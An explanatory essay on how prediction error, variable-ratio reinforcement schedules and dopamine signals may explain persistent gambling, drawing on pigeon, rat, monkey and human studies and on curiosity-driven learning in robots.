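# How gambling and variable rewards exploit motivation driven by prediction error, in people and in machines

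## Three kinds of error signal and the puzzle of the losing game

Gambling means staking money on an outcome that depends at least partly on chance. Commercial games cost their players money on average, because operators pay out less than they take in. Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) point out in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* that gamblers widely accept that "the house always wins", yet they still play. The British regulator, the Gambling Commission, reports in *Commission publishes third annual Gambling Survey for Great Britain* (2026) that 47% of adults had gambled in the past four weeks, or 27% excluding people who only entered lottery draws.

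One family of explanations starts from prediction error, the difference between what someone expected and what happened. People, animals and many computer programs learn by correcting their expectations in proportion to these errors. The errors usually shrink with learning, but they never disappear when the outcome is random, so a slot machine can keep producing them for as long as someone pays to play. Whether these errors keep people playing depends on the kind of error and on what the brain does with it.

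### Measuring surprise

A commuter expects the bus at 8:10 and it comes at 8:14. The prediction error is four minutes. Writing ô for the predicted outcome and o for the actual one:

E = |o − ô|

*How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan's paper on curiosity in robots, uses the same measure, the distance between the predicted event and the actual one. This distance has no sign, so a bus four minutes early produces as much error as a bus four minutes late, and the measure doesn't show whether the commuter was pleased.

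Reward prediction error does have a sign, and it concerns only how good the outcome was. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, defines it as the reward received minus the reward predicted:

δ = r − V

A waiter who expects a £5 tip and gets £8 has an error of +£3. A £2 tip gives −£3. The error then corrects the prediction, and in the standard formula, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the correction is a fixed fraction of the error:

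new V = old V + α × δ

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. *Stimulus-Dependent Adjustment of Reward Prediction Error in the Midbrain* applied this rule trial by trial to subjects who received either juice, scored as 1, or a tasteless liquid, scored as 0. Suppose α is one half and the waiter gets £8 every night. The prediction climbs from £5 to £6.50 to £7.25, and the errors shrink towards zero, from £3 to £1.50 to 75p. The tip stays the same, but it eventually has almost no effect on what the waiter expects.

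There is good evidence that prediction error drives learning, rather than the mere pairing of a cue with a reward. The review *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* describes a procedure called blocking, in which animals first learn that cue A means reward, then get A and B together, followed by the same reward. They learn nothing about B, because A already predicted the reward in full and left no error to learn from. Dopamine neurons appear to carry this signed error. Unsigned errors may also matter in the brain. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) discusses newer theories in which they help the brain learn regularities unrelated to reward.

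Some error never goes away. If one squares the errors before averaging them, the total splits exactly in two:

average squared error = (true average − prediction)² + variance of the outcome

Learning can reduce the first term to zero, but it cannot reduce the variance, which is the irreducible error. After some months the commuter knows that the bus comes at 8:13 on average, but traffic lights still shift each arrival by a minute or two either way. A die is a purer case, because the best single prediction of a roll (3.5) and the typical miss (1.7) are the same on the millionth roll as on the first.

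Learning progress, finally, is the speed at which error falls:

learning progress = average error earlier − average error now

A commuter whose predictions were off by six minutes in the first week and by two in the fourth has made four minutes of progress. If they are still off by two in the fifth week, the commuter has made no further progress. Oudeyer and Kaplan warn that the two average errors in the formula must come from the same sort of situation. If a robot stops trying to predict how a leaf moves in the wind and turns to a white wall, its error will fall sharply even though it has learned nothing.

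### Three ways error can drive behaviour

A system that simply seeks error acts so as to make E as large as possible. This is less perverse than it sounds, because whatever one cannot yet predict is often whatever one has yet to learn. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, reviewed robots built on this principle and found that it works well when the world is learnable and the noise is even. In messier surroundings the robot gets stuck. It might keep running into a wall, for instance, because it can never predict the bounce. (AI researchers' stock name for such a trap is the noisy television.)

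Value learning uses error differently. A value learner uses δ to correct its estimate of what each action is worth, then picks the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't seek δ itself, so it can keep choosing a good reward that is perfectly predictable. Schultz describes a cycle in which a better-than-expected reward raises the prediction, so that only a still better reward will produce a positive error next time. Schultz thinks this cycle steers animals towards the best rewards available and may also make them restless and greedy.

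The third possibility is progress-seeking, which means going wherever prediction error is falling fastest. A progress-seeker stays with an activity while its predictions are improving, and leaves once it has mastered the activity or stopped improving. Oudeyer and colleagues proposed this as a way to keep robots from getting stuck on noise, since error on pure noise does not fall. People seem to do something similar. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and Mars let participants move freely between environments containing noisy but learnable sequences, and participants were more likely to stay where they were making more progress. One theory goes further and holds that feeling good consists of falling prediction error.

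Several of these ideas draw on predictive processing, a general theory that the brain's main job is prediction. In this theory, the brain constantly guesses what its incoming signals will be and compares the guesses with what arrives. It can remove a mismatch, or error, by changing its guess about what is out there (perception), by slowly revising the model that produces the guesses (learning), or by moving the body so that the world comes to match the prediction (action). It also weights every error by its precision, meaning how far it trusts that error. A driver in fog, for example, gives less weight to what they see. It seems strange that such a brain would seek out a slot machine. Neither a better guess nor a better model will remove the errors, and almost the only action that will is walking away. A brain that had worked out how random the machine is should presumably give individual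 results little weight and lose interest.

### A game that pays 50p one time in six

Clark and colleagues built a simplified slot machine for the laboratory. It has two reels with the same six pictures on each. The player or the computer picks a picture on the left reel, and then the right reel spins. If it stops on the matching picture, which happens on one play in six, the player wins 50p.

A learner who knows the odds expects 50p × 1/6, or 8.3p, from each play. On a win the reward prediction error is 50 − 8.3 = +41.7p. On a loss it is 0 − 8.3 = −8.3p. There are five losses for every win, so the average is

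(1/6 × 41.7) + (5/6 × −8.3) = 0

and the good surprises exactly cancel the bad ones.

The unsigned error does not cancel out. Its typical size, the square root of the average squared error, is 18.6p on both the first play and the ten-thousandth because learning cannot reduce it, so learning progress is zero.

A beginner is slightly better off in this respect. Someone who starts out expecting nothing has a typical error of 20.4p, which learning the game can reduce to 18.6p but no further.

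Researchers disagree about the exact formula for progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for ignoring its sign. This makes no difference for a player who knows the odds, because that player's progress is zero. It could matter a little for a player who judges progress from the last dozen plays. Chance alone moves the average error up and down over so few plays, and these changes no longer cancel out when their signs are ignored, so the player would register some progress where there was none.

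Clark's volunteers paid no stake and could not lose money. If they had paid 10p a play, they would have lost an average of 1.7p each time, as on a real slot machine. The prediction error, δ, would still have been +41.7p or −8.3p, because a known, fixed stake lowers the reward received and the reward expected by the same amount. The same holds for a stake of £1, at which the player would lose an average of nearly 92p a play. So for someone who knows the odds, the prediction errors carry no information about whether the game is worth playing.

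### Why anyone keeps playing

If the surprises cancel out and nothing more can be learned, why does anyone keep playing a game that loses money?

People have ordinary reasons for playing a losing game. Asked why they gamble, 84% of adults in the Gambling Commission's survey cited the chance of winning big money, 69% said gambling is fun and 53% said it is exciting. Someone who spends £10 on an evening of bingo may be buying a night out for about the price of a cinema ticket, and 78% of gamblers described their feelings about gambling as positive or neutral. We don't need a theory of prediction error to explain why people pay for entertainment, though one might help explain why gambling is entertaining.

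The ordinary answers don't explain why some people keep gambling when it is plainly harming them. The two main classifications of mental disorders, the DSM-5 and the ICD-11, both recognise gambling disorder, a persistent pattern of gambling that continues despite significant distress or impairment. *The prevalence of gambling and problematic gambling* (Tran, Wardle et al., 2024) pooled representative surveys from around the world and estimated that 1.41% of adults engage in problematic gambling, a somewhat wider category that includes anyone at substantial risk of harm. The figure was 15.8% among people who play online casino games or slots. The Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* found that 2.4% of adults in 2025, about 1.3 million people, reached the threshold for problem gambling, a score of at least 8 out of 27 on a nine-question screening index.

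A screening score is not a diagnosis, and these numbers vary considerably with the survey method. SBC News (2026), a trade publication, compared the regulator's 2024 estimate of 2.7% with roughly 1% from a health survey of England in the same year. The Gambling Commission attributes much of the gap between online and in-person surveys to people under-reporting their problems when an interviewer is involved. Even on the lower figures, the group accounts for a disproportionate share of losses. The World Health Organization's *Gambling* (2024) estimates that around 60% of all losses come from people gambling at harmful levels.

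### What each drive predicts about the game

An error-seeker should never stop playing, because the typical error stays at 18.6p per play and the stake is irrelevant to it. It should prefer a version that wins half the time, where the typical error rises to 25p, and have no interest in a machine that always pays out 8.3p. This resembles gambling, but a pure error-seeker would be just as content to watch someone else's dice or static on a screen, and very few people watch static compulsively. If error-seeking helps explain gambling, something must tie it to reward.

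A value learner should eventually stop playing, because at a 10p stake its estimate settles around −1.7p a play, which is worse than doing nothing. Settling can take a while because the average loss is small compared with the 18.6p scatter in results. A player going by results alone needs about 500 plays before the loss is twice what chance would typically produce, and after 100 plays about 15% of players would still be ahead. This slow learning can explain why someone stays at the machine for a long afternoon, but not why they keep playing for years.

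A value learner will keep playing a losing game indefinitely only if something distorts its error signal. A small distortion would be enough. If a player's expectations shift twice as far after a good surprise as after a bad one of the same size, the estimated payout settles at about 14.3p instead of 8.3p, and a 10p stake looks worthwhile. There is a hint of a similar imbalance in problem gamblers. Caltech's *How Different Learning Modes May Explain Problem Gambling* describes a brain-imaging study in which 20 problem gamblers relied more on slow learning than 20 recreational gamblers did when learning from losses, and were worse at abandoning a losing strategy in time. The groups were small, and one such comparison cannot show whether slow learning leads to problem gambling or results from it.

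A progress-seeker should be the first to quit, because the game has so little to teach. It might keep playing if it believed it was improving. Clark and colleagues suggest that gambling games may harness a learning system that evolved for activities involving skill, where coming close is a sign of improvement. A player who mistakes chance for skill would then feel they were making progress when they weren't.

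Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, gave 382 people four families of cartoon monsters and asked them to guess which of two foods each monster liked. Three families followed a rule, and in the fourth the answer was random. Participants then had 250 guesses to spend on any of the families, and the models that best fitted their choices included a term for learning progress. Yet those who had been told to learn as much as possible spent 36.9% of their time on the random family, well above the 25% expected if they had no preference. Those without such instructions spent 23.4%. So wanting to learn does not reliably keep people away from an unlearnable task, and may even draw them to one, presumably because they can't easily tell a random task from a difficult one. This makes it less certain than the arithmetic suggests that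 someone seeking learning progress would leave a slot machine early.

An experimenter could separate these predictions by changing one feature of the game at a time. Raising the stake should deter only the value learner. Adding a hidden pattern to the reels should bring the progress-seeker back until it has learned the pattern. The simplest change, making payouts regular while keeping their average the same, may be the most informative. A value learner that responds only to the average should keep playing as before, while an error-seeker should stop. Psychologists ran a version of this comparison on pigeons and rats long before anyone framed it in terms of prediction error.

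## Variable-ratio schedules in pigeons, rats and people

The pigeons and rats worked in an operant chamber, a box where a hungry animal can earn food by repeating a simple action. A pigeon pecks a key on the wall and a rat presses a bar. B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who invented the chamber, first tried irregular rewards around 1930, when he ran low on homemade food pellets one Saturday afternoon. He began rewarding his rats' presses only once a minute and, to his surprise, they pressed more. He and Charles Ferster later recorded about a quarter of a billion responses, mostly from pigeons, to find out how the rule for handing out food affects behaviour.

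A schedule of reinforcement is a rule that determines when a response earns a reward. *Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957) starts from four basic ones. A ratio schedule gives a reward after a certain number of responses, while an interval schedule rewards the first response after a certain time. The number or time can be fixed or vary around an average.

| Schedule | What earns food | Typical pattern |
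|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every 100th peck, say | A pause after each meal, then a fast run |
| Variable ratio | An unpredictable number of pecks, averaging 100 | Fast pecking with few pauses |
| Fixed interval | The first peck after 5 minutes | Slow at first, speeding up as food comes due |
| Variable interval | The first peck after an unpredictable wait, averaging 3 minutes | Steady, moderate pecking |

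Individual birds differed widely from these patterns. One pigeon, fed every 360 pecks on average, sustained about seven pecks a second in one session and then stopped for more than an hour in the next. Another bird on the same schedule pecked in bursts separated by pauses of 10 to 70 seconds and never sustained a high rate.

Pigeons peck fast on variable-ratio schedules largely because faster pecking earns more food. To show this, Ferster and Skinner wired two chambers together. The first pigeon worked on a variable ratio, and each time it earned a meal, a meal also became available for the second pigeon's next peck. Both birds could therefore eat equally often and at equally unpredictable times, but only the first could get food sooner by pecking faster. By the fourth session, the first bird was pecking two to three times a second and the second bird less than once a second. A second pair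 gave a much less clear result, but later work with more pairs confirmed the difference.

Unpredictability has more effect on the pauses. When Ferster and Skinner switched a pigeon from an average of 360 pecks per meal to exactly 360, it kept working but began to slow down or pause soon after eating, and once took 45 minutes to earn a meal. The previous section ended by proposing this comparison. The pigeon matched neither the simple value learner nor the error-seeker, and behaved more like a value learner that also keeps track of when food is due. Just after a meal on the fixed schedule, the next one is always 360 pecks away, but on the variable schedule the next peck might bring food.

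### Skinner's slot machine

The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 10* (2022) reproduces a passage in which Skinner called the variable-ratio schedule "the heart of all gambling devices and systems". Knapp (1997), in *Behaviorism and Public Policy*, collected his scattered remarks on the subject. Skinner thought that immediate consequences control behaviour, so a gambler's long-term loss is "almost irrelevant" to why the gambler keeps betting. He also described how a con man "stretches" the ratio, letting the victim win often at first and then less and less. An early run of luck that slowly worsens could do the same by accident. (He suggested, too, that near-misses encourage people to play on.)

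Knapp points out that the comparison with slot machines isn't exact. Ferster and Skinner took their 360-peck average from a list of 19 numbers between 1 and 720, so after 719 unrewarded pecks the next one was certain to be rewarded. A slot machine uses what psychologists call a random-ratio schedule, which has no such limit. If it pays on one play in 360, about one wait in seven will last longer than 720 plays, and a long wait doesn't make the next play any more likely to win. The difference between the schedules probably matters little in practice. James, O'Malley and Tunney (2016), in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, note that the few studies comparing the two found no clear difference in behaviour.

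### Why rare rewards are hard to give up on

An animal that received food for only some of its responses usually keeps responding longer after the food stops than an animal that received food for every response. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Extinction is the decline of a response that is no longer rewarded.

The effect is puzzling if rewards simply strengthen a habit, because the animal that got food every time should then have the strongest habit and be the last to quit. The Rescorla–Wagner rule from the previous section makes the same wrong prediction. If a meal counts as 1, an animal that always gets food expects 1 from each response, and one that gets food half the time expects about 0.5. When the food stops, each unrewarded response removes the same fraction of the remaining expectation, so the animal that started lower gets close to zero sooner.

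Things look different if the animal is trying to work out whether the world has changed. Suppose food used to follow a response with probability p, and a learner starts out thinking it equally likely that this is still true or that the food has stopped for good. An unrewarded response is certain if the food has stopped and has probability 1 − p if it hasn't. After n unrewarded responses in a row,

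odds that the food has stopped = 1 / (1 − p)ⁿ to 1

If half of all responses used to be rewarded, each failure doubles the odds that rewards have stopped. Starting from even odds, they reach 32 to 1 on the fifth failure, the first time they pass 20 to 1. If one response in six used to be rewarded, each failure multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and it takes 17 failures to pass 20 to 1. The table compares these figures with the Rescorla–Wagner rule's predictions at a learning rate of 0.1. A different learning rate or cut-off would change the numbers in the last column but not reverse their order.

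| Responses that used to pay | Failures before the odds reach 20 to 1 | Failures before expected reward drops below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 29 |
| One in two | 5 | 22 |
| One in six | 17 | 12 |
| One in ten | 29 | 7 |

When rewards are rare, the number of failures in the middle column is close to 3/p, so halving the reward rate roughly doubles the persistence. Animals show the same pattern. In *On rationalism and optimality* (2012), the psychologist Gallistel calls it an established fact that the number of trials to extinction is inversely proportional to the earlier probability of reward. He knew of no theory based on strengthening associations that predicted this. His longer paper, *Extinction from a rationalist perspective* (2012), derives the effect from Bayesian inference, assuming that animals have evolved to notice when the odds change.

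This doesn't rule out learning from prediction errors, but the learner also needs some way to tell one situation from another. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* cites a simulation in which an artificial learner used the time since its last reward to infer which situation it was in, and this learner showed the effect.

Older explanations rely on feelings and cues rather than inference. The psychologist Abram Amsel argued that an unrewarded response is frustrating, and that an animal on a partial schedule learns to keep responding when frustrated because food often follows. An animal that has always received food for responding doesn't feel this frustration until the food stops, so it hasn't learned to continue. John Capaldi proposed an explanation closer to habit, in which the memory of an unrewarded response becomes a cue to respond again because doing so has often brought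 food.

All three accounts predict that rarer rewards will produce more persistence, which makes them hard to separate. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb, in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, concluded that the effect depends on experience of unrewarded trials and not on the overall rate of reward. This fits Amsel's and Capaldi's accounts well. It counts against the idea that an animal only tracks meals per minute, but less clearly against the idea that it counts failures, as in the calculation above. None of the accounts is complete. Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017), in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, point out that the effect sometimes reverses when the same animal learns about both a reliable and an unreliable cue.

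If the inference account is roughly right, persistence through a losing streak needn't be irrational. A player of Clark's one-in-six game has little reason to suspect a fault after ten straight losses. But a working slot machine never stops paying out, so a player watching for a change will never find one. The effect can explain why people keep playing through a bad run, but not why they accept an average loss that was there from the start.

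### A simulated machine that stopped paying

James and colleagues looked for the effect in 122 people at the University of Nottingham, using a simulated three-reel slot machine. On each trial a player could gamble or skip. A losing gamble cost 3p and a winning one paid between 10p and 30p. The machine paid out on 70% of gambles for some players and 30% for others, and the gap between trials was either 3 or 10 seconds. Once a player had won £10, the machine stopped paying without warning, and the experimenters counted how many of the next 50 chances to gamble the player took.

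Players who were used to winning 30% of the time held on much longer than those used to winning 70% of the time. The paper's regression model implies that the 30% group made about another 19 gambles with the short gap and 26 with the long one, while the 70% group made about 8 and 6. A learner waiting for 20 to 1 odds that wins had stopped would have needed 9 failures on the 30% machine and 3 on the 70% machine. People took two or three times as many, but the ratio between the two machines was roughly the same.

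Part of the difference may come from practice, because the lean group had gambled far longer before the wins stopped. An average gamble earned about 4p on the lean machine and 13p on the generous one, so reaching £10 would have taken roughly 250 gambles on the first and 75 on the second.

The evidence that the long gap increased persistence is weaker. Eighteen people dropped out and were replaced, and about four in five of them were in the group with rare wins and long gaps. Most said the session clashed with other commitments. The researchers also excluded three people from that group who had quit almost as soon as the wins stopped. The dropouts and exclusions could both have left the group with unusually patient players.

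While the machines were paying, people gambled more on the one that paid out more. *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013) found something similar in a choice experiment. Irregular rewards made people somewhat more likely to stick with an option after the rewards ended, but had a much larger negative effect on how often they chose it before then. So irregular rewards seem to make people slower to give up an option without making it more attractive.

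### Pigeons that choose the poorer option

Skinner and Margaret Vaughan wrote in 1983, as quoted by Knapp, that people gamble "because of the unpredictability of the results". *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* describes an experiment by Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall that bears on this claim. A pigeon chooses between two keys, and a coloured light then comes on for 10 seconds. After the left key, the light is red one time in five, and food always follows; the rest of the time it is blue, and food never follows. The right key also produces one of two colours, but food follows each colour half the time. A hundred choices therefore yield about 20 meals on the left key and about 50 on the right.

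The pigeons came to prefer the left key. A taste for uncertainty can't explain this, because the right key is more uncertain. If a meal again counts as 1, the typical error at the moment of choice is 0.5 on the right and 0.4 on the left, so a bird seeking error should choose the right key. A bird that picks the right key also stays uncertain for the full 10 seconds, whereas on the left the light shows at once whether food will come.

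The signals are essential. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons*, birds generally chose according to how much food each option gave on average when the lights were uninformative. When the lights were informative, the birds preferred an option that gave less food, and over the last five sessions they earned an average of about 51 rewards, compared with 92 with uninformative lights.

Pigeons may want uncertainty resolved, but the left key usually signals that no food is coming. They may simply be attracted to the red light and pay little attention to the blue one. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, discuss theories of how signals become rewarding in their own right. According to one of these, delay reduction theory, a signal becomes rewarding when it indicates that food is closer than before. The red light does this, while the lights on the right leave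 the chance of food at one half.

The same idea can be expressed in terms of reward prediction error. A bird that has just pecked the left key expects 0.2 of a meal. Red raises this to 1, an error of +0.8, and blue lowers it to 0, an error of −0.2. Blue comes up four times as often as red, so the errors cancel on average. But a bird that gave extra weight to good surprises would come to overvalue the left key, like the gambler in the previous section who learned more from wins than from losses.

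Another result suggests that surprise matters as well as the light. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes an experiment in which some pigeons preferred a key with a signalled 50% chance of food to one that always led to food. The light that signalled food meant it was certain on both keys, but only the 50% key left the pigeons uncertain until a light appeared. Pigeons also seem to be drawn to bigger prizes. In an experiment described in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, they preferred a one-in-five chance of 10 pellets, an average of 2, to a guaranteed 3.

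González-Barriga and Orduña (2024), in *Rats’ performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue*, note that researchers have treated these pigeons as a model of pathological gambling. The evidence from people is weaker. *Human Choice Predicted by Obtained Reinforcers, Not by Reinforcement Predictors* describes a video game version in which players who said they gambled chose the poorer, signalled option 56.5% of the time, compared with 23% for other players. The groups clearly differed, but the gamblers' choices were still close to chance. The comparison also can't show whether gambling caused the preference. A slot machine pays out almost as soon as it shows the result, whereas the pigeons had a 10-second warning.

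### Does the schedule make gambling addictive?

In a caption titled *Variable ratio schedules of reinforcement*, the textbook publisher Macmillan describes the schedule as "addicting to people and rats alike". Nautilus' *Addicted to Anticipation* goes further, stating that gambling addiction "rests on intermittent reinforcement alone". Critics of phone apps often make similar arguments.

The Nautilus article also reports that more than 95% of gamblers never develop an addiction. Even among people who play slots or online casino games, about five in six have no serious problem, based on the survey estimate in the previous section. So exposure to the schedule is not enough on its own to cause addiction. This doesn't mean the schedule is harmless, since smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it.

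The animal experiments support the popular claim less than they seem to. Ferster and Skinner kept their pigeons underweight, and pecking was the only way to get food in the chamber. A hungry bird that pecks fast when this brings food sooner is not obviously compulsive, and response rate doesn't measure harm. Pigeons also give up when food requires too many pecks. One bird, newly moved to a variable-ratio schedule, slowed down so much that it didn't finish the 1,980 pecks required for its next meal in the four hours left in the session.

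Slot machines also pay out less than players put in. A pigeon risks only effort, and the Nottingham players were spending their winnings. Fifty losses in a row would have cost them £1.50 out of £10. Skinner argued that the ratio can be gradually raised until a pigeon uses more energy pecking than it gets back in food, and that a person on a similar schedule steadily loses money. A player could move from a winning game to a losing one in this way, but the evidence that early luck keeps people gambling is weak. James and colleagues cite a simulated slot machine study by Kassinove and Schare in which a big win did not affect how long people kept playing, although one big win is not the same as a lucky streak.

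Some evidence suggests that heavy gamblers persist longer without reward. James and colleagues describe an experiment in which frequent gamblers took longer than recreational ones to stop responding after partial reward. It included only 19 frequent gamblers, three of them pathological, and years of gambling could have produced the difference. In James and colleagues' own experiment, more impulsive players tended to persist longer after the wins stopped. Traits such as impulsivity may help explain why the same schedule affects people differently.

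Skinner saw the variable-ratio schedule at work in hunting, fishing, art and scientific research as well as gambling, and credited it with his own dedication to the laboratory. He objected to gambling because it "commits a person to repetitious, stultifying behavior" and produces nothing useful. He could explain why some people gamble much more than others only by their different histories of reward, which, as Knapp observes, are hard to reconstruct. He dismissed the gambler's excitement as a by-product of the schedule and said little about what an uncertain reward does in the brain.

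## Dopamine neurons when reward is uncertain

Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons release to influence other neurons. Many of these dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain and send dopamine to the striatum, a brain region that helps animals learn from rewards and choose what to do. Dopamine neurons respond strongly to an unexpected reward. The response fades as the reward becomes predictable, but never completely if the reward stays uncertain.

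### Syrup with a known probability

Theories of dopamine and gambling often start from an experiment that Christopher Fiorillo, Philippe Tobler and Wolfram Schultz published in 2003. Two macaque monkeys watched pictures on a screen. Each picture stayed up for two seconds, and then a spout sometimes delivered a little raspberry syrup. The chance of syrup was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on which of five pictures had appeared. Nothing the monkeys did affected the outcome, but they licked the spout more when syrup was more likely, so they had evidently learned what the pictures meant.

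The researchers recorded 188 dopamine neurons and found that most of the brief responses matched reward prediction error. The neurons barely reacted to syrup that was certain to come. When uncertain syrup arrived, they fired a burst that was bigger the less likely the syrup had been. If a squirt counts as 1, its arrival produces a prediction error of 0.25 after the 75% picture and 0.75 after the 25% picture. When the syrup did not come, firing dropped below its resting rate. The pictures also set off bursts, which were bigger when syrup was more likely.

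These bursts persisted through thousands of pairings. They are the irreducible error described in the opening section, observed in single cells. A slot machine win should keep producing them for as long as someone plays.

The neurons' firing also climbed slowly during the two-second wait and peaked when the syrup was due, which nobody had reported before. This ramp was largest at a probability of 0.5, smaller at 0.25 and 0.75, and absent when the outcome was certain. At 0.5, 29% of the neurons showed a significant increase, compared with 9% when syrup was guaranteed. The change was modest, with the average rate in one group of neurons rising from 2.5 to 3.9 impulses a second.

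The ramp responds to uncertainty only when a reward depends on it. The neurons showed no ramp when one neutral picture led to another half the time. When the monkeys were waiting to find out which of two amounts of syrup they would get, the ramp was largest if the amounts were far apart. Explaining gambling as error-seeking leaves out this link to reward.

Fiorillo and his co-workers suggested that such a ramp might make gambling rewarding in itself. They reasoned that when an animal in the wild can't predict a reward, it usually hasn't found the right cue yet, so it benefits from being drawn to uncertain rewards and learning more about them. This attraction doesn't help a gambler predict wins in a casino, because there is no cue to find.

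### An artefact of averaging?

*Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* (Niv, Duff and Dayan, 2005) proposed that the ramp might not exist on any single trial. A neuron can't fire less than zero times a second, and dopamine neurons fire only two to four times a second at rest, so their firing can rise much more for a good surprise than it can fall for a bad one. In the monkeys, it rose by up to about 270% for good surprises and fell by only about 55% for bad ones. When researchers add up the spikes across trials, positive and negative errors that should cancel therefore leave a net increase in firing.

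Suppose the neurons show bad surprises at only a fraction d of their true size. For a reward of 1 that arrives with probability p, the average signal at the moment of truth is

p × (1 − p) − (1 − p) × d × p = (1 − d) × p(1 − p)

With d at one sixth, as in Niv and colleagues' simulation, the average is 0.21 when p is 0.5, 0.16 when p is 0.25 or 0.75, and zero when the outcome is certain. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward, so the average looks just like an uncertainty signal even though each neuron encodes only prediction errors.

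That accounts for the average at the end of the wait. To explain the climb towards it, Niv and colleagues relied on temporal-difference learning, a relative of the Rescorla–Wagner rule that updates predictions from moment to moment within a trial:

δ(t) = r(t) + V(t) − V(t − 1)

Here r(t) is any reward at moment t and V(t) is the reward still expected. If syrup arrives on one trial, the learner raises its prediction for the last moment before delivery. On the next trial, expected reward jumps at that moment, causing a small surprise slightly earlier than the first. Over many trials these surprises move back towards the picture, and so do disappointments. If the neurons respond less strongly to disappointments than to equally large surprises, their average firing over trials rises towards the time of reward.

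Niv and colleagues also doubted that the ramp, even if real, could explain the decision to gamble. In their model, an animal chooses between options by the value that each option's cue predicts, and the ramp comes only after the cue. If the ramp acted as an extra reward, learning should pass its value back to the cue, and the cue for a 50% chance of reward should produce a disproportionately large burst. But they describe the bursts as rising roughly in a straight line with the probability of reward, which suggests that the ramp adds little or no value. On this view, a ramp might make a spin exciting but would not make people return to the machine.

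Within weeks, the original team of Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz replied in *Evidence that the delay-period activity of dopamine neurons corresponds to reward uncertainty*. They pointed out that if the ramp consists of old errors travelling backwards, it should be higher when the same picture led to syrup last time. They found no such difference in 51 of 54 neurons, and chance alone would produce about three exceptions. They also compared pictures that offered a 50% chance of 0.05, 0.15 or 0.5 ml. The ramp grew with the amount at stake, but the burst on delivery was the same size for all three amounts. If travelling errors caused the ramp, it should have been the same size for all three as well.

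The reply seriously weakens the idea that errors move back step by step. It is less effective against the warning about averages, and Fiorillo and colleagues conceded that it is hard to be sure whether firing climbs on single trials. One result also fit poorly with their own explanation. The ramp was smaller when the picture disappeared a second before the syrup was due, even though a monkey without a picture to go by should be less certain about the timing. Niv and colleagues could explain this, because animals learn more slowly across such a gap and slower learning produces a flatter ramp.

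The equal bursts are puzzling because a prize ten times larger should produce a much larger error. Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, suggests that dopamine neurons scale down the error they signal by how much the reward is expected to vary. A win on a slot machine with huge prizes might then produce no bigger a burst than a win on one with small prizes. In this theory, uncertainty weakens the brief dopamine signal, which is nearly the opposite of what people usually mean when they say that unpredictable rewards give a dopamine hit.

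### Where later recordings leave the ramp

Other laboratories have since found dopamine ramps in tasks with little or no uncertainty. *Dopaminergic signalling of uncertainty and the aetiology of gambling addiction* (Zack, St. George and Clark, 2020) describes a 2013 experiment by Howe and colleagues in which rats ran through a maze to reach food. Dopamine rose steadily as the rats got closer, even after they knew the maze well, which suggested that the signal reflected nearness to the food rather than uncertainty. But a 2015 rat experiment by Hart and colleagues found a sustained dopamine signal that grew with the variance of the reward and didn't fade with learning.

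Wang, Toyoshima and colleagues (2021), in *Tonic firing mode of midbrain dopamine neurons continuously tracks reward values*, recorded 99 dopamine neurons while monkeys watched a bar whose green area showed how much liquid they would get. As the green area grew, 19 of the neurons gradually fired faster. Those 19 did not ramp up when a different bar signalled an unpredictable amount. This counts against the idea that dopamine neurons generally ramp up when reward is uncertain, but the study did not repeat the 2003 experiment. The unpredictable reward was always between 0.1 and 0.3 ml, so the monkeys never risked getting nothing, and the researchers had selected the 19 neurons because their firing tracked a growing reward.

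Dopamine release also seems to depend on whether the animal has to act for its reward. Goedhoop, Arbab and Willuhn (2023), in *Anticipation of Appetitive Operant Action Induces Sustained Dopamine Release*, trained 25 male rats with a five-second light. Twelve then received a food pellet automatically, while the other 13 had to press a lever that appeared when the light went off to get one. Dopamine rose equally in both groups when the light came on, but it stayed high only in the rats that were about to press. Cutting the chance of food from 100% to 50% did not change this plateau. A slot machine player presses first and then waits, so this kind of signal should come before the spin, not during it.

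*Tamping Ramping* (2015) offers three explanations that could all be true at once: uncertainty about when an action will happen, a role for dopamine in speeding up decisions, and a running signal of average reward. Some predictive-processing theorists think dopamine signals precision instead. Dopamine activity is hard to explain partly because dopamine neurons don't all do the same thing. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (2024) describes mouse recordings in which 16 of 52 neurons encoded reward and 9 encoded the cue.

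The brief error signal has held up much better, with some refinement. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task* (2024), Hill, Hickman and colleagues trained monkeys to bid for juice. The monkeys' bids for the same amount varied from trial to trial, and their dopamine responses varied with the bids. So the r and V in the formula probably represent what a reward is worth to the animal at that moment, which for a gambler may differ a good deal from its monetary value.

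Dopamine ramps do occur, but most of those recorded more recently seem to track the value or nearness of a reward, or an action about to earn it. The case for a separate ramp that tracks uncertainty still depends heavily on the 2003 recordings and is too weak to support a theory of gambling by itself.

### How errors that cancel can still attract

Learning more from good surprises than from bad ones is enough to explain why someone might overvalue a gamble, even without a ramp in dopamine activity.

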